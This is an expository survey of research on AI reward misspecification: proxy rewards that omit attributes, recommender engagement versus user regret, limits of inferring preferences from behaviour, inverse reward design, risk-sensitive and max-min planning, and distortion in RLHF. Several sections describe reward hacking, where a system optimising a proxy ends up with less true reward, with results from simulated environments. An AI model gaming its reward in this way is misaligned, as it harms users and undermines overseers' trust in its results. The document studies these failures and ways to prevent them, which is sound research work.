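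Milli and colleagues developed a test for missing features. Their robots used no prior and chose the weights that made the human's orders most probable. The researchers proved that such a robot will follow its first order if some set of weights would make the ordered action the best one. A robot with a prior may not, because the prior can outweigh a single order. The robot with the test obeys for ten rounds and checks what fraction of the orders it would have followed if each had been the first. If the fraction is not close to one, features are probably missing, and the robot keeps obeying. This robot earned more reward than the original when features were missing and as much when none were. The simulated humans made only the kind of random mistakes that the robots assumed, so the test may work less well on people, whose mistakes follow patterns.

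The practical advice is to include too many features rather than too few. However, extra features give the system more weights to learn and, under a uniform prior, make extreme preferences seem more common.

### What happens when a system optimises the wrong thing

A *proxy reward* is the reward function that a designer writes down or a system learns, which may differ from the true one. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask how much harm a system can do if its proxy permanently leaves something out. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always wants more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. Each attribute has a minimum value. The system's proxy increases with some of the attributes and ignores the rest, and the system raises the proxy as far as resources allow.

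They prove that the person's utility eventually falls to any given level u, however low, under two conditions:

- For every utility level, the set of affordable states that are worth at least that much is *compact*, which means closed and bounded. Loosely, any sufficiently large change to the world is either unaffordable or bad.
- The minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives a simple case that satisfies the first condition. The person values happiness x and beauty y equally, so a state is worth x + y, and a state is possible if 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20. The proxy is x alone. Suppose both start at 3, for a total of 6. If beauty cannot fall below 0, the system lowers it to 0 and raises happiness to about 4.25, which is also the new total. If beauty can fall to −100, happiness rises only to about 4.32, while the total drops to about −96. Because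 the proxy leaves out beauty, the system will give up any amount of it for even the smallest gain in happiness.

The first condition fails if a trade stays worthwhile no matter how far it goes. In another of Neth's examples, x + y can be at most 5 and a state is worth x + 2y to the person. A system that optimises only y gives up one unit of x for each unit of y, and the person gains every time.

Neth has two objections to the theorem. First, it shows what would happen if an omitted attribute could fall far enough, and perhaps it cannot. In the happiness example, if both attributes start at 2 and cannot fall below 0, the system raises the total from 4 to 4.25. Second, the compactness condition excludes every utility function with a lower limit, although a proxy can do harm under those too. Neth instead proposes the condition that some omitted attribute starts above its minimum, and that every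 feasible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than the start. Optimising the proxy then eventually leaves the person worse off than before. This conclusion is weaker than unlimited harm, but a designer could plausibly check the condition.

Listing every attribute would not remove the danger either. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study systems that value all the right attributes but trade them off differently from people. For example, a system that runs a restaurant might value both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, yet give up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. Cross and colleagues prove that a proxy of this kind can drive human value down to a given level if and only if some efficient state, one in which no attribute can rise without another falling, is worth that little to people. The theorem shows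 only that such proxies exist, and they note that estimating the probability of a catastrophe would require a prior over the proxies that training might produce. A system that remains uncertain about the trade-offs can also correct its estimates of them from later evidence, but it cannot do this for an attribute it cannot represent.

People can correct the system from outside by replacing its proxy at regular intervals. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this can work if the system doesn't waste resources and each new proxy contains the attributes that currently matter most for the resources they use. Small improvements in the proxy are then real improvements, until the world has changed enough for other attributes to matter more. If the system can waste resources without limit, the best guarantee comes from switching it off immediately. Neth objects that choosing the right proxies requires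 measuring every attribute, and that people use proxies because they can't do that. A more modest plan is to stop the system whenever things seem to be getting worse, which requires only that people can tell whether things are getting better or worse and that the system allows them to stop it.

### Engagement without regret

Recommender systems are a practical case, because platforms can easily measure what people click on and watch but not whether they are glad they did. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a feed whose value is the sum of four scores, for advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. Suppose the scores start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. If the system optimises only revenue and engagement, the total can rise to 20, when all four scores are 5, before falling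 to about 14 as diversity and well-being approach zero. A company that evaluated the system early would have found a real improvement.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter's ranking algorithm by comparing it with a chronological feed. The algorithm amplified emotional and hostile content about political opponents, which users said made them feel worse about the other side. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, according to a summary by Pandey and Milli, but they did not prefer the political tweets it selected. Engagement was therefore a reasonable guide to what users wanted in general but a poor guide to which political tweets they wanted.

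More of the same data may not correct a bad prior. Stanford (2026) reported on a study of the For You feed on X (formerly Twitter), in which scholars found that an algorithm drifts further from users' stated values as it gets better at reading their behaviour. Stated values are an imperfect standard, since people may describe the reader they would like to be. But a platform that treats behaviour as the only standard has no way to discover that users' behaviour and stated values disagree.

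*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models a user who decides deliberately whether to engage with an item, but whose impulses determine for how long. If someone means to watch one video and stays for 40 minutes, their behavior shows that the first video looked worthwhile but reveals little about the value of the time after it. If a platform counts every minute as a benefit, each session reinforces the mistake. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) proposes measuring regret as what the user lost by following a recommendation instead of choosing something else.

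In the AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell called the reliance on measurable goals a large structural bias in how people build AI systems. He hoped that work on assistance games would help a company such as Facebook give its system richer goals than behavioural feedback allows.

Worst-case testing does not solve the problem if the slate uses the same measurements. Suppose an analyst compares feed A, which averages 40 minutes and 12 clicks a day, with feed B, which averages 25 minutes and 8 clicks. The slate contains every utility function that weights minutes and clicks at zero or more. Feed A is at least as good as feed B under all of them, so its largest regret is zero, the lowest possible.

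The analyst left out the number of minutes users regret, which is 20 for feed A and 2 for feed B. A user who values each minute at 1 point but loses 2 points for each regretted minute gets 0 points from feed A and 21 from feed B. The analyst would not have found this user however many combinations of minutes and clicks they tested. The zero was correct for the slate, but anyone who took it as evidence that feed A was safe would have been as misled as someone with a narrow prior.

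### When behaviour cannot settle the question

The assistant may never learn which utility function is right, even if the right one is in the support of its prior and it sees everything a person does. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. Observers see only the behaviour that the two produce together.

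Observing a person's behaviour can't show whether they competently pursue a utility function u or have the opposite function, −u, and always do what is worst by it. Both hypotheses predict the same behaviour in every situation, so each observation is equally probable under both, and Bayes' rule leaves their odds unchanged. If the odds start at 99 to 1 in favour of competence, they will still be 99 to 1 after a million observations.

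A prior that favours simple explanations does little to rule out the perverse person. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. The perverse description is hardly longer than the competent one because it adds only two minus signs. Other absurd descriptions are simpler still, such as a person who wants nothing and just happens to act this way, or one whose only desire at each moment is to do whatever they are doing. A realistic description has to specify what the person wants and how large each of their biases is. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without a formal proof, that this makes it considerably longer, so the prior would favour the absurd descriptions.

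They also apply an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues. If every reward function is possible, then any policy has, under at least one of them, at least half the worst regret that any policy could have. The assistant that tossed a fair coin over the dawn flight was a small example, since its largest expected regret was exactly half the worst possible.

Few people think their customers are trying to fail, so a designer can reasonably give that hypothesis almost no weight. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people dismiss such hypotheses when they judge one another. They call the beliefs involved *normative assumptions* and argue that these cannot come from observing behaviour alone.

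Less extreme cases are harder to dismiss. Someone who watches videos until two in the morning may love them or be unable to stop. If both explanations predict the same viewing, a prior of 70 to 30 stays at 70 to 30 no matter how many nights the platform records. A survey or a time limit that the user sets in the afternoon might distinguish the two. But treating these as better evidence than the viewing assumes that people know in the afternoon what is good for them and act against it at night.

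Most methods of inverse reinforcement learning assume that people are close to optimal apart from random mistakes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that no realistic model of behaviour will be completely right. For example, people discount the future inconsistently, and many are averse to risk. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that an arbitrarily small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. In its experiments, however, the reward error consistently shrank as the model of the person improved. A designer can therefore expect better models to help, but cannot be sure that a nearly correct one is good enough.

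### What unlimited data can distinguish

Suppose the designer does know exactly how a person's preferences produce their behaviour. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which reward functions would still fit infinite data. The table gives some of their results for a fixed environment.

| Source of data | What the data leave open |
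|---|---|
| Perfectly optimal behaviour | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Behaviour with random mistakes of a known kind | Bonuses that cancel out over time, and how an action's average reward divides among its possible results |
| Comparisons of short stretches of behaviour, with random mistakes of a known kind | Only the rewards for events that cannot happen |
| The same comparisons without mistakes | The unit of measurement, and in some environments much more |

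Mistakes can make comparisons more informative. If someone never makes mistakes, they always pick the better option, so their choices don't show whether it is better by one point or by fifty. If they make random mistakes, they might pick the better option 73 per cent of the time when the gap is one point and almost always when it is fifty, so the designer can estimate the gap from how often they pick it. This works only if the designer knows how the mistakes depend on the gap, which observation alone cannot show.

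The bonuses that cancel out come from *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount factor. Without discounting, a traveller who gains five points on entering an airport and loses five on leaving it makes the same choices as one who doesn't care about airports. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), this ambiguity remains in its model of expert behaviour however rich the data are.

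This is harmless as long as both halves of the bonus stay in place, but it matters if a system learns to value the means without the later cancellation. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the learned reward gives an intermediate step one-twentieth of the reward for the final goal. If the goal is worth 100 points but is always followed by 1,000 steps without reward, pursuing it earns an average of about 0.1 points per step. Staying at the intermediate step earns 5 points per step, so the system never goes on to the goal.

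The other ambiguity in the table matters when circumstances change. Suppose an airline assigns each passenger a window or aisle seat with equal probability. One traveller values a window seat at 10 and an aisle seat at 0, and another has the opposite preferences. A ticket is worth 5 to both, so they book the same flights. An assistant that has learned from these bookings can keep booking well for either of them. But if the airline starts letting passengers choose their seats, the assistant can't tell from the bookings which seat to pick.

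Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If actions have different results in the environment where a system learns and the one where it acts, the data may not constrain the rewards that matter in the new environment at all. The proof assumes that rewards depend on an action's result, as in the seat example. Data from several environments can help. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a proof that if those environments differ enough, what a system learns will carry over to new ones, even if it never identifies the full reward function. For the two travellers, a few bookings with an airline that offers a choice of seats would be enough.

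In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) treat all reward functions that fit the data as equally plausible and plan for the worst of them, so in effect the data define a slate of candidate reward functions.

Pooling choices from many people adds another ambiguity. Suppose 59 per cent of anonymous users choose response A over response B. The standard formula for noisy choices fits this result if everyone prefers A by about 0.36 points. It also fits if two-thirds prefer A by 2 points and one-third prefer B by 5, in which case B has the higher average reward. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, with at least two types of user, no method can learn the ranking by average reward without information about who made each choice. Several choices from each user would help here, because the minority would choose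 B almost every time.

### When people change

All these corrections assume that the population and its preferences stay the same. But the company may have fitted its prior to early adopters or to residents of one country. If a new tax rule raises the share of record-keepers from 1 to 5 per cent, deleting old messages is no longer best on average, even though the prior was accurate when the company fitted it. The assistant can still identify individual record-keepers from their behaviour, but its first decisions for each new user will be wrong more often than the company expects.

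A change in one person's preferences is harder to detect, because evidence about the old preferences counts against the new ones. Suppose someone is an ordinary user for 100 days, searches old mail on 20 of them, and then becomes a record-keeper because of a lawsuit. An assistant that assumes people never change will be almost certain that the user is not a record-keeper. It will need about 100 more days, on average, to reach even odds, compared with 12 for a new user.

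A designer can shorten the delay by having the assistant allow for changes in the user. If the assistant assumes that an ordinary user has a 0.1 per cent chance of becoming a record-keeper each day, its odds that the user is a record-keeper never fall below about 1 to 1,000, and it recovers in about 18 days. The assumed rate of change is another prior, and if it is too high, the assistant will mistake an unusual week for a lasting change.

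People may also still be learning what they like. A newcomer to a music service who plays one jazz album, one opera and one metal album may be exploring, but a system that assumes settled tastes will treat all three as favourites. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods for modelling imperfect people generally assumed that a person's way of acting stays fixed, and studies how to infer rewards from someone who is still learning.

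The system may change what users want. If a feed recommends angry political videos and users come to enjoy them, later data will seem to confirm that the original recommendations were right. More observation cannot show whether users would have been happier with their earlier tastes, because the platform has no data on what would have happened without the videos.

Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that the real version of the assistance game has many people in it and rewards that change over time. He also said that only academic researchers collect their data, stop, and then run a test, while companies keep training their systems as data arrive. He saw an advantage in assistance games because their mathematics includes this continuing adjustment.

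### Is there a utility function to find?

Some people's preferences may not fit any single utility function. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) discusses choices in which neither option is better but the two are not equally good either. For example, someone who books a holiday in Lisbon rather than Barcelona may have had no preference between them. If Lisbon became €10 cheaper, a person who was exactly indifferent would choose it, while a person facing a hard choice might remain torn. An assistant that fits a utility function to the booking will still record a preference for Lisbon, and if the person had no preference, further data cannot reveal a true one.

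Preferences can also depend on irrelevant details. Armstrong and Mindermann cite one experiment where the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and another where question order changed people's stated values. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) concedes that a preference model at best compresses many dimensions into a single number. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) objects more broadly to developers using preferences as a substitute for values, and to methods that treat those preferences as uniform and unchanging.

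A utility function can still be a useful model for some decisions. Neth notes that his argument about harmful proxies needs only a ranking of states from worse to better, which can have gaps. The woman who rescued her father's messages may be unable to say how many gigabytes of storage they are worth. Before emptying the trash, the assistant only needs to know that she would rather have a cluttered mailbox than lose them.

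A designer can represent the gaps by giving one person a set of utility functions and counting an option as better only if every function in the set ranks it higher. For the traveller, one function would rank Lisbon above Barcelona and another would do the reverse, but both would rank catching the plane above missing it. The assistant can then get the traveller to the airport on time and leave the choice of city to them. It should not expect more questions to reduce the set to one function, since a traveller who keeps being asked will eventually name a city just to end the questions.

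## Can data and worst-case search be combined?

An assistant needs a rule for cases where its candidate utility functions disagree. Several researchers use data to narrow or weight the candidates, then plan cautiously over those that remain. In a simple case, Lazzati and Metelli's method plans for the worst reward function that fits the data. Other methods use different kinds of data, and many are less cautious.

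### A stated reward as evidence

The data can be a reward function that a designer has written. In the running example of *Inverse Reward Design*, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward function on maps of dirt and grass, and it works. Later the robot comes across lava, which Alice never thought about. Her reward function is good evidence of what she wants on dirt and grass, but it is no evidence that she doesn't mind lava.

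In the paper's model, every route ξ has a list of features φ(ξ), such as the number of squares of each terrain it crosses. The true reward for a route is the weighted sum w·φ(ξ). Alice writes down weights w̃, which serve as a proxy for w, with probability

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp( β × E[ w·φ(ξ) ] ),

where the average E is over the routes that a robot following w̃ would take on the training map. Alice is thus exponentially more likely to write a reward function if the behaviour it produces in training scores well on her true weights. The number β says how good she is at this. Bayes' rule combines this likelihood with a prior over w.

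The training map has no lava, so the lava weight contributes nothing to any route's score. Alice's reward function is therefore equally likely whatever her true lava weight is. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for the lava weight is the same as its prior.

Suppose this prior gives equal probability to lava weights of −10, 0 and 10. A shortcut across one lava square saves four steps, and each step has a reward of −1. The average lava weight is zero, so crossing gains 4 points on average, and a robot that maximises average reward crosses. Under the worst of the three weights, crossing loses 6 points, so a robot that plans for the worst case goes round. A prior with an average lava weight of −5 would also keep the averaging robot out of the lava, but whoever chose it would have to suspect in advance that new terrain is usually bad.

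The posterior is hard to compute because normalizing the likelihood requires solving a planning problem for every reward function Alice could have written. The researchers tried two approximations. One uses a random sample of these reward functions. The other treats the robot's behaviour on the training map as if Alice had demonstrated it β times, then applies ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

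They tested the method on grid maps. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps also had lava in 5 per cent of the squares. They counted the runs in which the robot entered a lava square. With a separate feature for each terrain, the cautious robot reliably avoided lava, unlike one that took the written reward literally. In another version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but on the new maps one read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. Rewarding either sensor's reading would have produced the same behaviour in training. The robot could not tell which one Alice meant, so it went to a square that both sensors identified as the target.

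A harder test replaced the terrain labels with 50 raw measurements per square. The designer fitted the reward by regression on 1,000 examples each of dirt, grass and target. The cautious robot had no lava feature, but it still avoided lava because lava's measurements differed from those of the other terrains. It did worse when the designer first trained a classifier to sort squares into the three familiar types. The classifier could label a lava square as the target, and the robot then planned with the wrong label.

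The robot also did better when it assumed the worst reward function separately for each square instead of for the whole route. Letting the adversary change its choice at each step exaggerated the danger in the example of the outward and return flights, but here the exaggeration made up for the robot's limited sample of reward functions. Such a sample is more likely to include a function that penalises lava than one that penalises every bad terrain at once.

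The main drawback of this caution is that the robot also avoids good surprises. It would stay away from a pot of gold if any plausible reward function gave gold a negative weight. The researchers expected that the robot would need to ask the designer follow-up questions.

A worst-case search can help choose those questions. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis start with a posterior over reward functions and a list of possible environments. For each environment, they find the policy with the lowest average regret under the posterior. They then pick the environment where that lowest average regret is highest and ask an expert for a demonstration there. If this regret is zero in every environment on the list, the average reward function gives an optimal policy in all of them.

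They tried this on a maze with three goals and some lava. In a fixed maze, the expert always walks to the nearest goal and never reveals the other two. Their algorithm added obstacles that forced the expert to take new routes, and it found all three goals. Alice could similarly learn to penalise lava by testing on a map that contains some, but only if somebody had put such a map on the list.

### Between the average and the worst case

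After the data have weighted the slate, the designer still has to decide how much caution to apply. Planning only for the worst case can make a system useless, as with a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy motorway. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, therefore maximise a mixture:

λ × (average score) + (1 − λ) × (average score over the worst outcomes).

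Both averages are over the prior or posterior on reward functions. The second covers only the worst outcomes, and the designer chooses what share of the distribution that includes, for example the worst 5 per cent. Financial analysts call it the *conditional value at risk*. The system maximises the ordinary average when λ = 1 and considers only the worst outcomes when λ = 0.

In the mailbox example, suppose the designer looks at the worst 5 per cent of users. If the assistant deletes old messages, this group consists of the record-keepers (1 per cent of users, at −100) and some of the searchers (4 per cent, at 4), and averages −16.8. If it archives them, the worst 5 per cent average 3. Deleting has the higher overall average, 8.36 compared with 5.80, but it has the higher mixed score only if λ is above about 0.89.

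This rule avoids Savage's objection to worst-case rules, because its choice depends on how common record-keepers are. If they are one user in a million, the worst 5 per cent are nearly all searchers, and the assistant deletes whenever λ is above about 0.22. However, the rule needs a prior that is accurate in its tail, where data are scarcest.

Brown and colleagues first applied the rule to a factory that has to decide when to replace machine parts. Replacement is expensive. Doing nothing is usually cheap, but it occasionally causes very costly damage, and the risk grows as the machine ages. They drew 2,000 reward functions from a prior and looked at the worst 1 per cent. With λ = 1, the best policy never replaced any parts. As λ fell, the policy became more likely to replace them. With λ = 0, it sometimes replaced them in the two middle stages of ageing and always did in the last. Performance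 in the worst 1 per cent improved greatly, with only a small loss in average performance.

In the second experiment, a robot was given one demonstration on a grid of red and white squares. The demonstrator crossed only white squares, so the demonstration did not show how bad red ones were. The robot's cautious behavior at λ = 0 depended on how Brown and colleagues measured its score. When they measured it relative to the demonstrator's, the robot avoided red squares entirely at λ = 0 and took shortcuts through them as λ rose. When they used the absolute score, it took a shortcut through one red square even at λ = 0, because white squares might be bad too and the shortcut crossed fewer of them.

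The version that used relative scores beat both a pure worst-case method and a method that ignores risk, on both the average and the worst 5 per cent. This is weak evidence, because the researchers built the grid to show the method's benefits and scored every policy on the posterior their method had used for planning.

In small problems, a single linear program finds the best policy for a given λ. Choosing λ requires a judgment about how much risk is acceptable in the application. Brown and colleagues suggest that a vacuuming robot facing an unfamiliar floor pattern can take more risk than a car facing an unfamiliar object.

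### Rewards that correlate with a proxy

A designer may not have enough data for a posterior but still have reason to think that a proxy reward roughly tracks the true one. In 2025 Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan made this idea precise using a *reference policy*, such as a system's current behaviour. They call a proxy *r-correlated* with the true reward if the two have a correlation of r over the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. They define *reward hacking* as optimising such a proxy and ending up with less true reward than under the reference policy.

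Their remedy, occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), maximises the proxy minus a penalty for departing from the reference policy's behaviour. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead treat every reward function with correlation r as a member of a slate and look for the maximin policy. They score a policy by the average reward it earns, with later rewards counting for less, and put all the reward functions on one scale, so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. The lowest score in the slate then has an exact formula:

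r × E[proxy] − √(1 − r²) × √( χ² − E[proxy]² ).

E[proxy] is the new policy's average proxy reward, and χ² measures how far the new policy departs from the reference. χ² is one less than the sum, over every pair of situation and action, of the pair's squared frequency under the new policy divided by its frequency under the reference.

Suppose a feed currently shows cooking, music, news and sport equally often. Its proxy is clicks, which score +1 for cooking and music and −1 for news and sport. A policy that shows only cooking and one that splits its time evenly between cooking and music both have an average proxy reward of 1, but χ² is 3 for the first and 1 for the second. The table gives their worst-case scores, on a scale where the current feed always scores 0.

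| Correlation between clicks and true reward | Only cooking | Cooking and music |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| 0.4 | −0.90 | 0.40 |

Users might dislike cooking videos and love music even though clicks correlate with what they want. The mixed policy is safe in that case, because any loss on cooking comes with an equal gain on music. The cooking-only policy has no offsetting gain, so if r is 0.4 it could leave users worse off than the current feed. ORPO's penalty uses χ² without subtracting the squared proxy reward, so it penalises even the mixed policy for moving towards what users click on.

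The correlation r determines how much the proxy narrows the slate. If r is 1, only the proxy remains, and as r approaches 0, the slate includes more and more reward functions that are almost unrelated to the proxy. Liu and colleagues prove that if the true reward is in the slate, a policy's improvement over the reference policy is at least its worst-case score. This holds only if the policy does nothing that the reference policy never does. If the current feed never shows gambling videos, the correlation doesn't constrain their reward, and the adversary can make it arbitrarily low.

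Liu and colleagues tested the method in five simulated environments that other researchers had used to study reward hacking:

- In Traffic, the proxy rewards cars' speed, while the true reward depends on commuting time.
- In Pandemic, the proxy omits the political cost of restrictions.
- In Glucose, the proxy is a patient's expected costs, while the true reward depends on blood glucose.
- In Tomato, the proxy adds a bonus for standing at a sprinkler to the number of watered tomatoes.
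- In the language-model task, a model with 70 million parameters supplies the proxy, and one with 8 billion supplies the true reward.

The next table compares the max-min method with ORPO. The reference policy scores 0 in every column of scores.

| Environment | r used in training | True reward, ORPO | True reward, max-min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
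| Pandemic | 0.7 | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | 0.9 | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato | 0.4 | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 0.4 | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

The max-min policies have better worst cases in every environment, and the difference is very large in Traffic and Pandemic. Part of the gain comes from better estimates of how often a policy does things that the reference policy rarely does. When Liu and colleagues gave ORPO the same improved estimates, its worst case improved in all four environments they tried, and in Tomato it reached −1.1, better than max-min's. Those scores leave out situations that the reference policy never reached, and Liu and colleagues note that the max-min policy in Tomato spent less time in them.

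The results for true reward are mixed. ORPO earned more in three environments, although its designers had tuned it using the true reward, which a real designer could not do. In Pandemic, it did worse than the reference policy, which is reward hacking by definition. The max-min policies beat the reference in all five environments.

However, every worst-case score in the table is negative, so the theorem does not guarantee that any of these policies improves on the reference. The reference policy scores 0 under every reward function in the slate, so it has a better worst case than all the trained policies. The best possible worst-case score must therefore be at least 0, and training did not reach it, unless the score estimates are poor.

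### Known features and the choice of r

The slate in these experiments contains some very strange reward functions. Liu and colleagues also tried a narrower slate, in which every reward is a nonnegative weighted sum of known features. In Traffic and Pandemic, this *linear* version achieved positive worst-case scores over the features in the proxy (0.20 and 0.65), but the general version did not.

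They then let the adversary use the features of the true reward, including commuting time and political cost, which were not used in training. The linear version's worst case fell to −0.12 in Traffic and −0.17 in Pandemic, while the general version's stayed at −0.06 and −1.11. The linear version now did worse than the general one in Traffic but still did better in Pandemic, and it was no longer guaranteed to beat the reference in either. Narrowing the set of possible rewards helps only if the designer has listed the right features.

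The value of r matters even more, and the designer usually doesn't know it. In Traffic, the researchers trained max-min policies at nine values of r from 0.1 to 0.9. Only those trained at 0.3 and 0.4 earned more true reward than the reference policy, while ORPO beat the reference at seven of the nine matching settings. In Pandemic and Glucose, every value below 0.7 led to a policy worse than the reference. A lower r should keep a policy closer to the reference, so this result is another sign that training does not reliably optimise the intended objective.

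Liu and colleagues chose the r whose policy had the best worst-case score. In their full results, each policy faces an adversary restricted to the r used to train that policy. A higher r leaves the adversary fewer options, so the worst-case score of any policy with a positive proxy reward rises with r. Choosing r this way can therefore favour a high value even if the proxy is poor.

They suggest a better approach for designers who can obtain the true reward for some cases, which is to calculate the correlation in that sample and use the lower end of a confidence interval as r. With 50 independent cases and a sample correlation of 0.6, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.39 to 0.75. With 1,000 cases, it narrows to between 0.56 and 0.64. They also suggest minimising the largest regret across all values of r. They recommend starting with a moderate value if the designer has no information.

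### The worst-off group of users

A slate can also consist of groups of users. Standard *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a system on human comparisons, fits a single reward model to everyone's choices. Chakraborty and colleagues argued in 2024 that this can satisfy a majority while neglecting a minority. Their method, MaxMin-RLHF, infers groups from people's choices, fits a reward model to each group, and trains the system to maximise the average reward of whichever group gets the least. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) places MaxMin-RLHF among methods that optimise over hidden types of preference. The data determine which groups are on the slate, but the worst-case rule does not weight them by size.

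In the earlier example, 70 per cent of users want short answers and 30 per cent want long ones. If the system can't tell them apart, the max-min policy tosses a fair coin, which satisfies half of each group. It would do the same if only 1 per cent of users wanted long answers, even though always giving short ones would then satisfy 99 per cent.

Group Robust Preference Optimization, a related method from 2024, tells the system which group a user belongs to and minimises the largest training error of any group. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out a weakness. Suppose one group's answers are so inconsistent that its error cannot fall below 0.6, while another group's error could be 0.2. A policy with errors of 0.6 and 0.55 already has the smallest possible maximum, so lowering the second group's error would not improve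 the policy's score under this method. Regret avoids this problem because it compares each group's result with the best possible for that group.

Latham and Moharrami (2026) combine the average with a floor. Their method maximises the welfare of the whole population, with a penalty for straying from a reference policy, but requires that protected groups receive at least a set minimum. In the mailbox example, a floor of −10 for record-keepers would rule out deleting. If the assistant has to pick a single policy, archiving has the highest average of the remaining policies. The designer has to set the floor and know who the record-keepers are.

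### What comparisons leave open

Even a developer who cares only about the average user faces a worst-case problem, because comparisons don't fully reveal how much people care. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the possible loss in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They give each user their own utilities, between 0 and 1, and apply the standard formula for noisy choices to the difference between two utilities multiplied by a number β. With a higher β, people more reliably choose what they value more. At β = 5, someone who values A at 1 and B at 0 chooses A 99.3 per cent of the time. A training method's *distortion* is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means that the method could deliver only half of the best achievable average utility.

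The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) also describes the loss for a given set of comparison results as the worst loss over all the reward functions that could have produced them. Each candidate is a whole population with its own distribution of utility functions. The comparisons rule out some of these distributions, and the analyst looks for the worst of the rest, much as Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule uses the worst prior in a set.

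Some loss is unavoidable when each user makes only one comparison. Suppose β is 5 and there are many possible responses. About 20 per cent of users value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 80 per cent value the special response at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. When the special response is compared with another, the minority nearly always chooses it, while the majority rejects it only 62 per cent of the time because its preference is weak. Every comparison therefore comes out 50–50 across all users. The special response is worth 0.20 to the average user and each of the others 0.08, but no amount of this data can show which response is special.

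By refining this example, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 1.08 when β is 1 and 2.53 when β is 5. If each user makes several comparisons, this limit still applies to many standard methods, including RLHF, but a more elaborate one might use the links between one person's answers to do better.

*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves exactly this limit. It looks for a random mixture of responses that no other mixture beats more than half the time in direct comparisons, so it wins at least half the time against the mixture with the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues show that this is possible only if its own average utility is at least the highest average utility divided by the limit above.

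RLHF has weaker guarantees, especially because developers usually keep the trained model close to the original. The table shows how distortion grows when β is large.

| Method | Free to choose any response | Must stay close to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible with one comparison per user | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| RLHF | At least about β, at most of order β² | At least exponential in β, or unlimited, depending on which pairs people compare |

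To see how RLHF can go wrong, suppose β is 5 and there are three responses. For 97 per cent of users, A is worth 0.2, B is worth 0 and C is worth 1. For the other 3 per cent, B is worth 1 and the others are worth 0. People almost always compare A or B with C. B wins 3.6 per cent of its comparisons with C, mostly because of the minority, and A wins 3.2 per cent, so the fitted reward is higher for B than for A. If the original model almost never produces C and RLHF has to keep the model close to the original, it moves the model towards B, even though B is worth 0.03 to the average user and A is worth 0.19. Nash learning uses the few direct comparisons between A and B, and A wins about 71 per cent of these.

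This failure occurs only when there is a mismatch between the responses people compare and those the original model produces. Gölz and colleagues left open how badly RLHF can do without that mismatch. According to Brodkey and colleagues, Oko and colleagues (2026) have since shown that RLHF's distortion grows only in proportion to β if the compared responses are sampled independently from the original model and the developer limits extreme values of the fitted reward. Nash learning's distortion grows at the same rate, though the exact limits may differ.

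### Guarantees for every listed group

Distortion can be low for the whole population even when one group has a large loss. Brodkey and colleagues (October 2026) extend the guarantee to every group on a list at once, comparing each with the best single mixture of responses for that group. This is difficult because groups overlap. A user may be a parent, over 60 and a coffee expert, but can receive only one response. Treating every combination of groups separately would split the data too finely, since 20 groups can produce over a million combinations.

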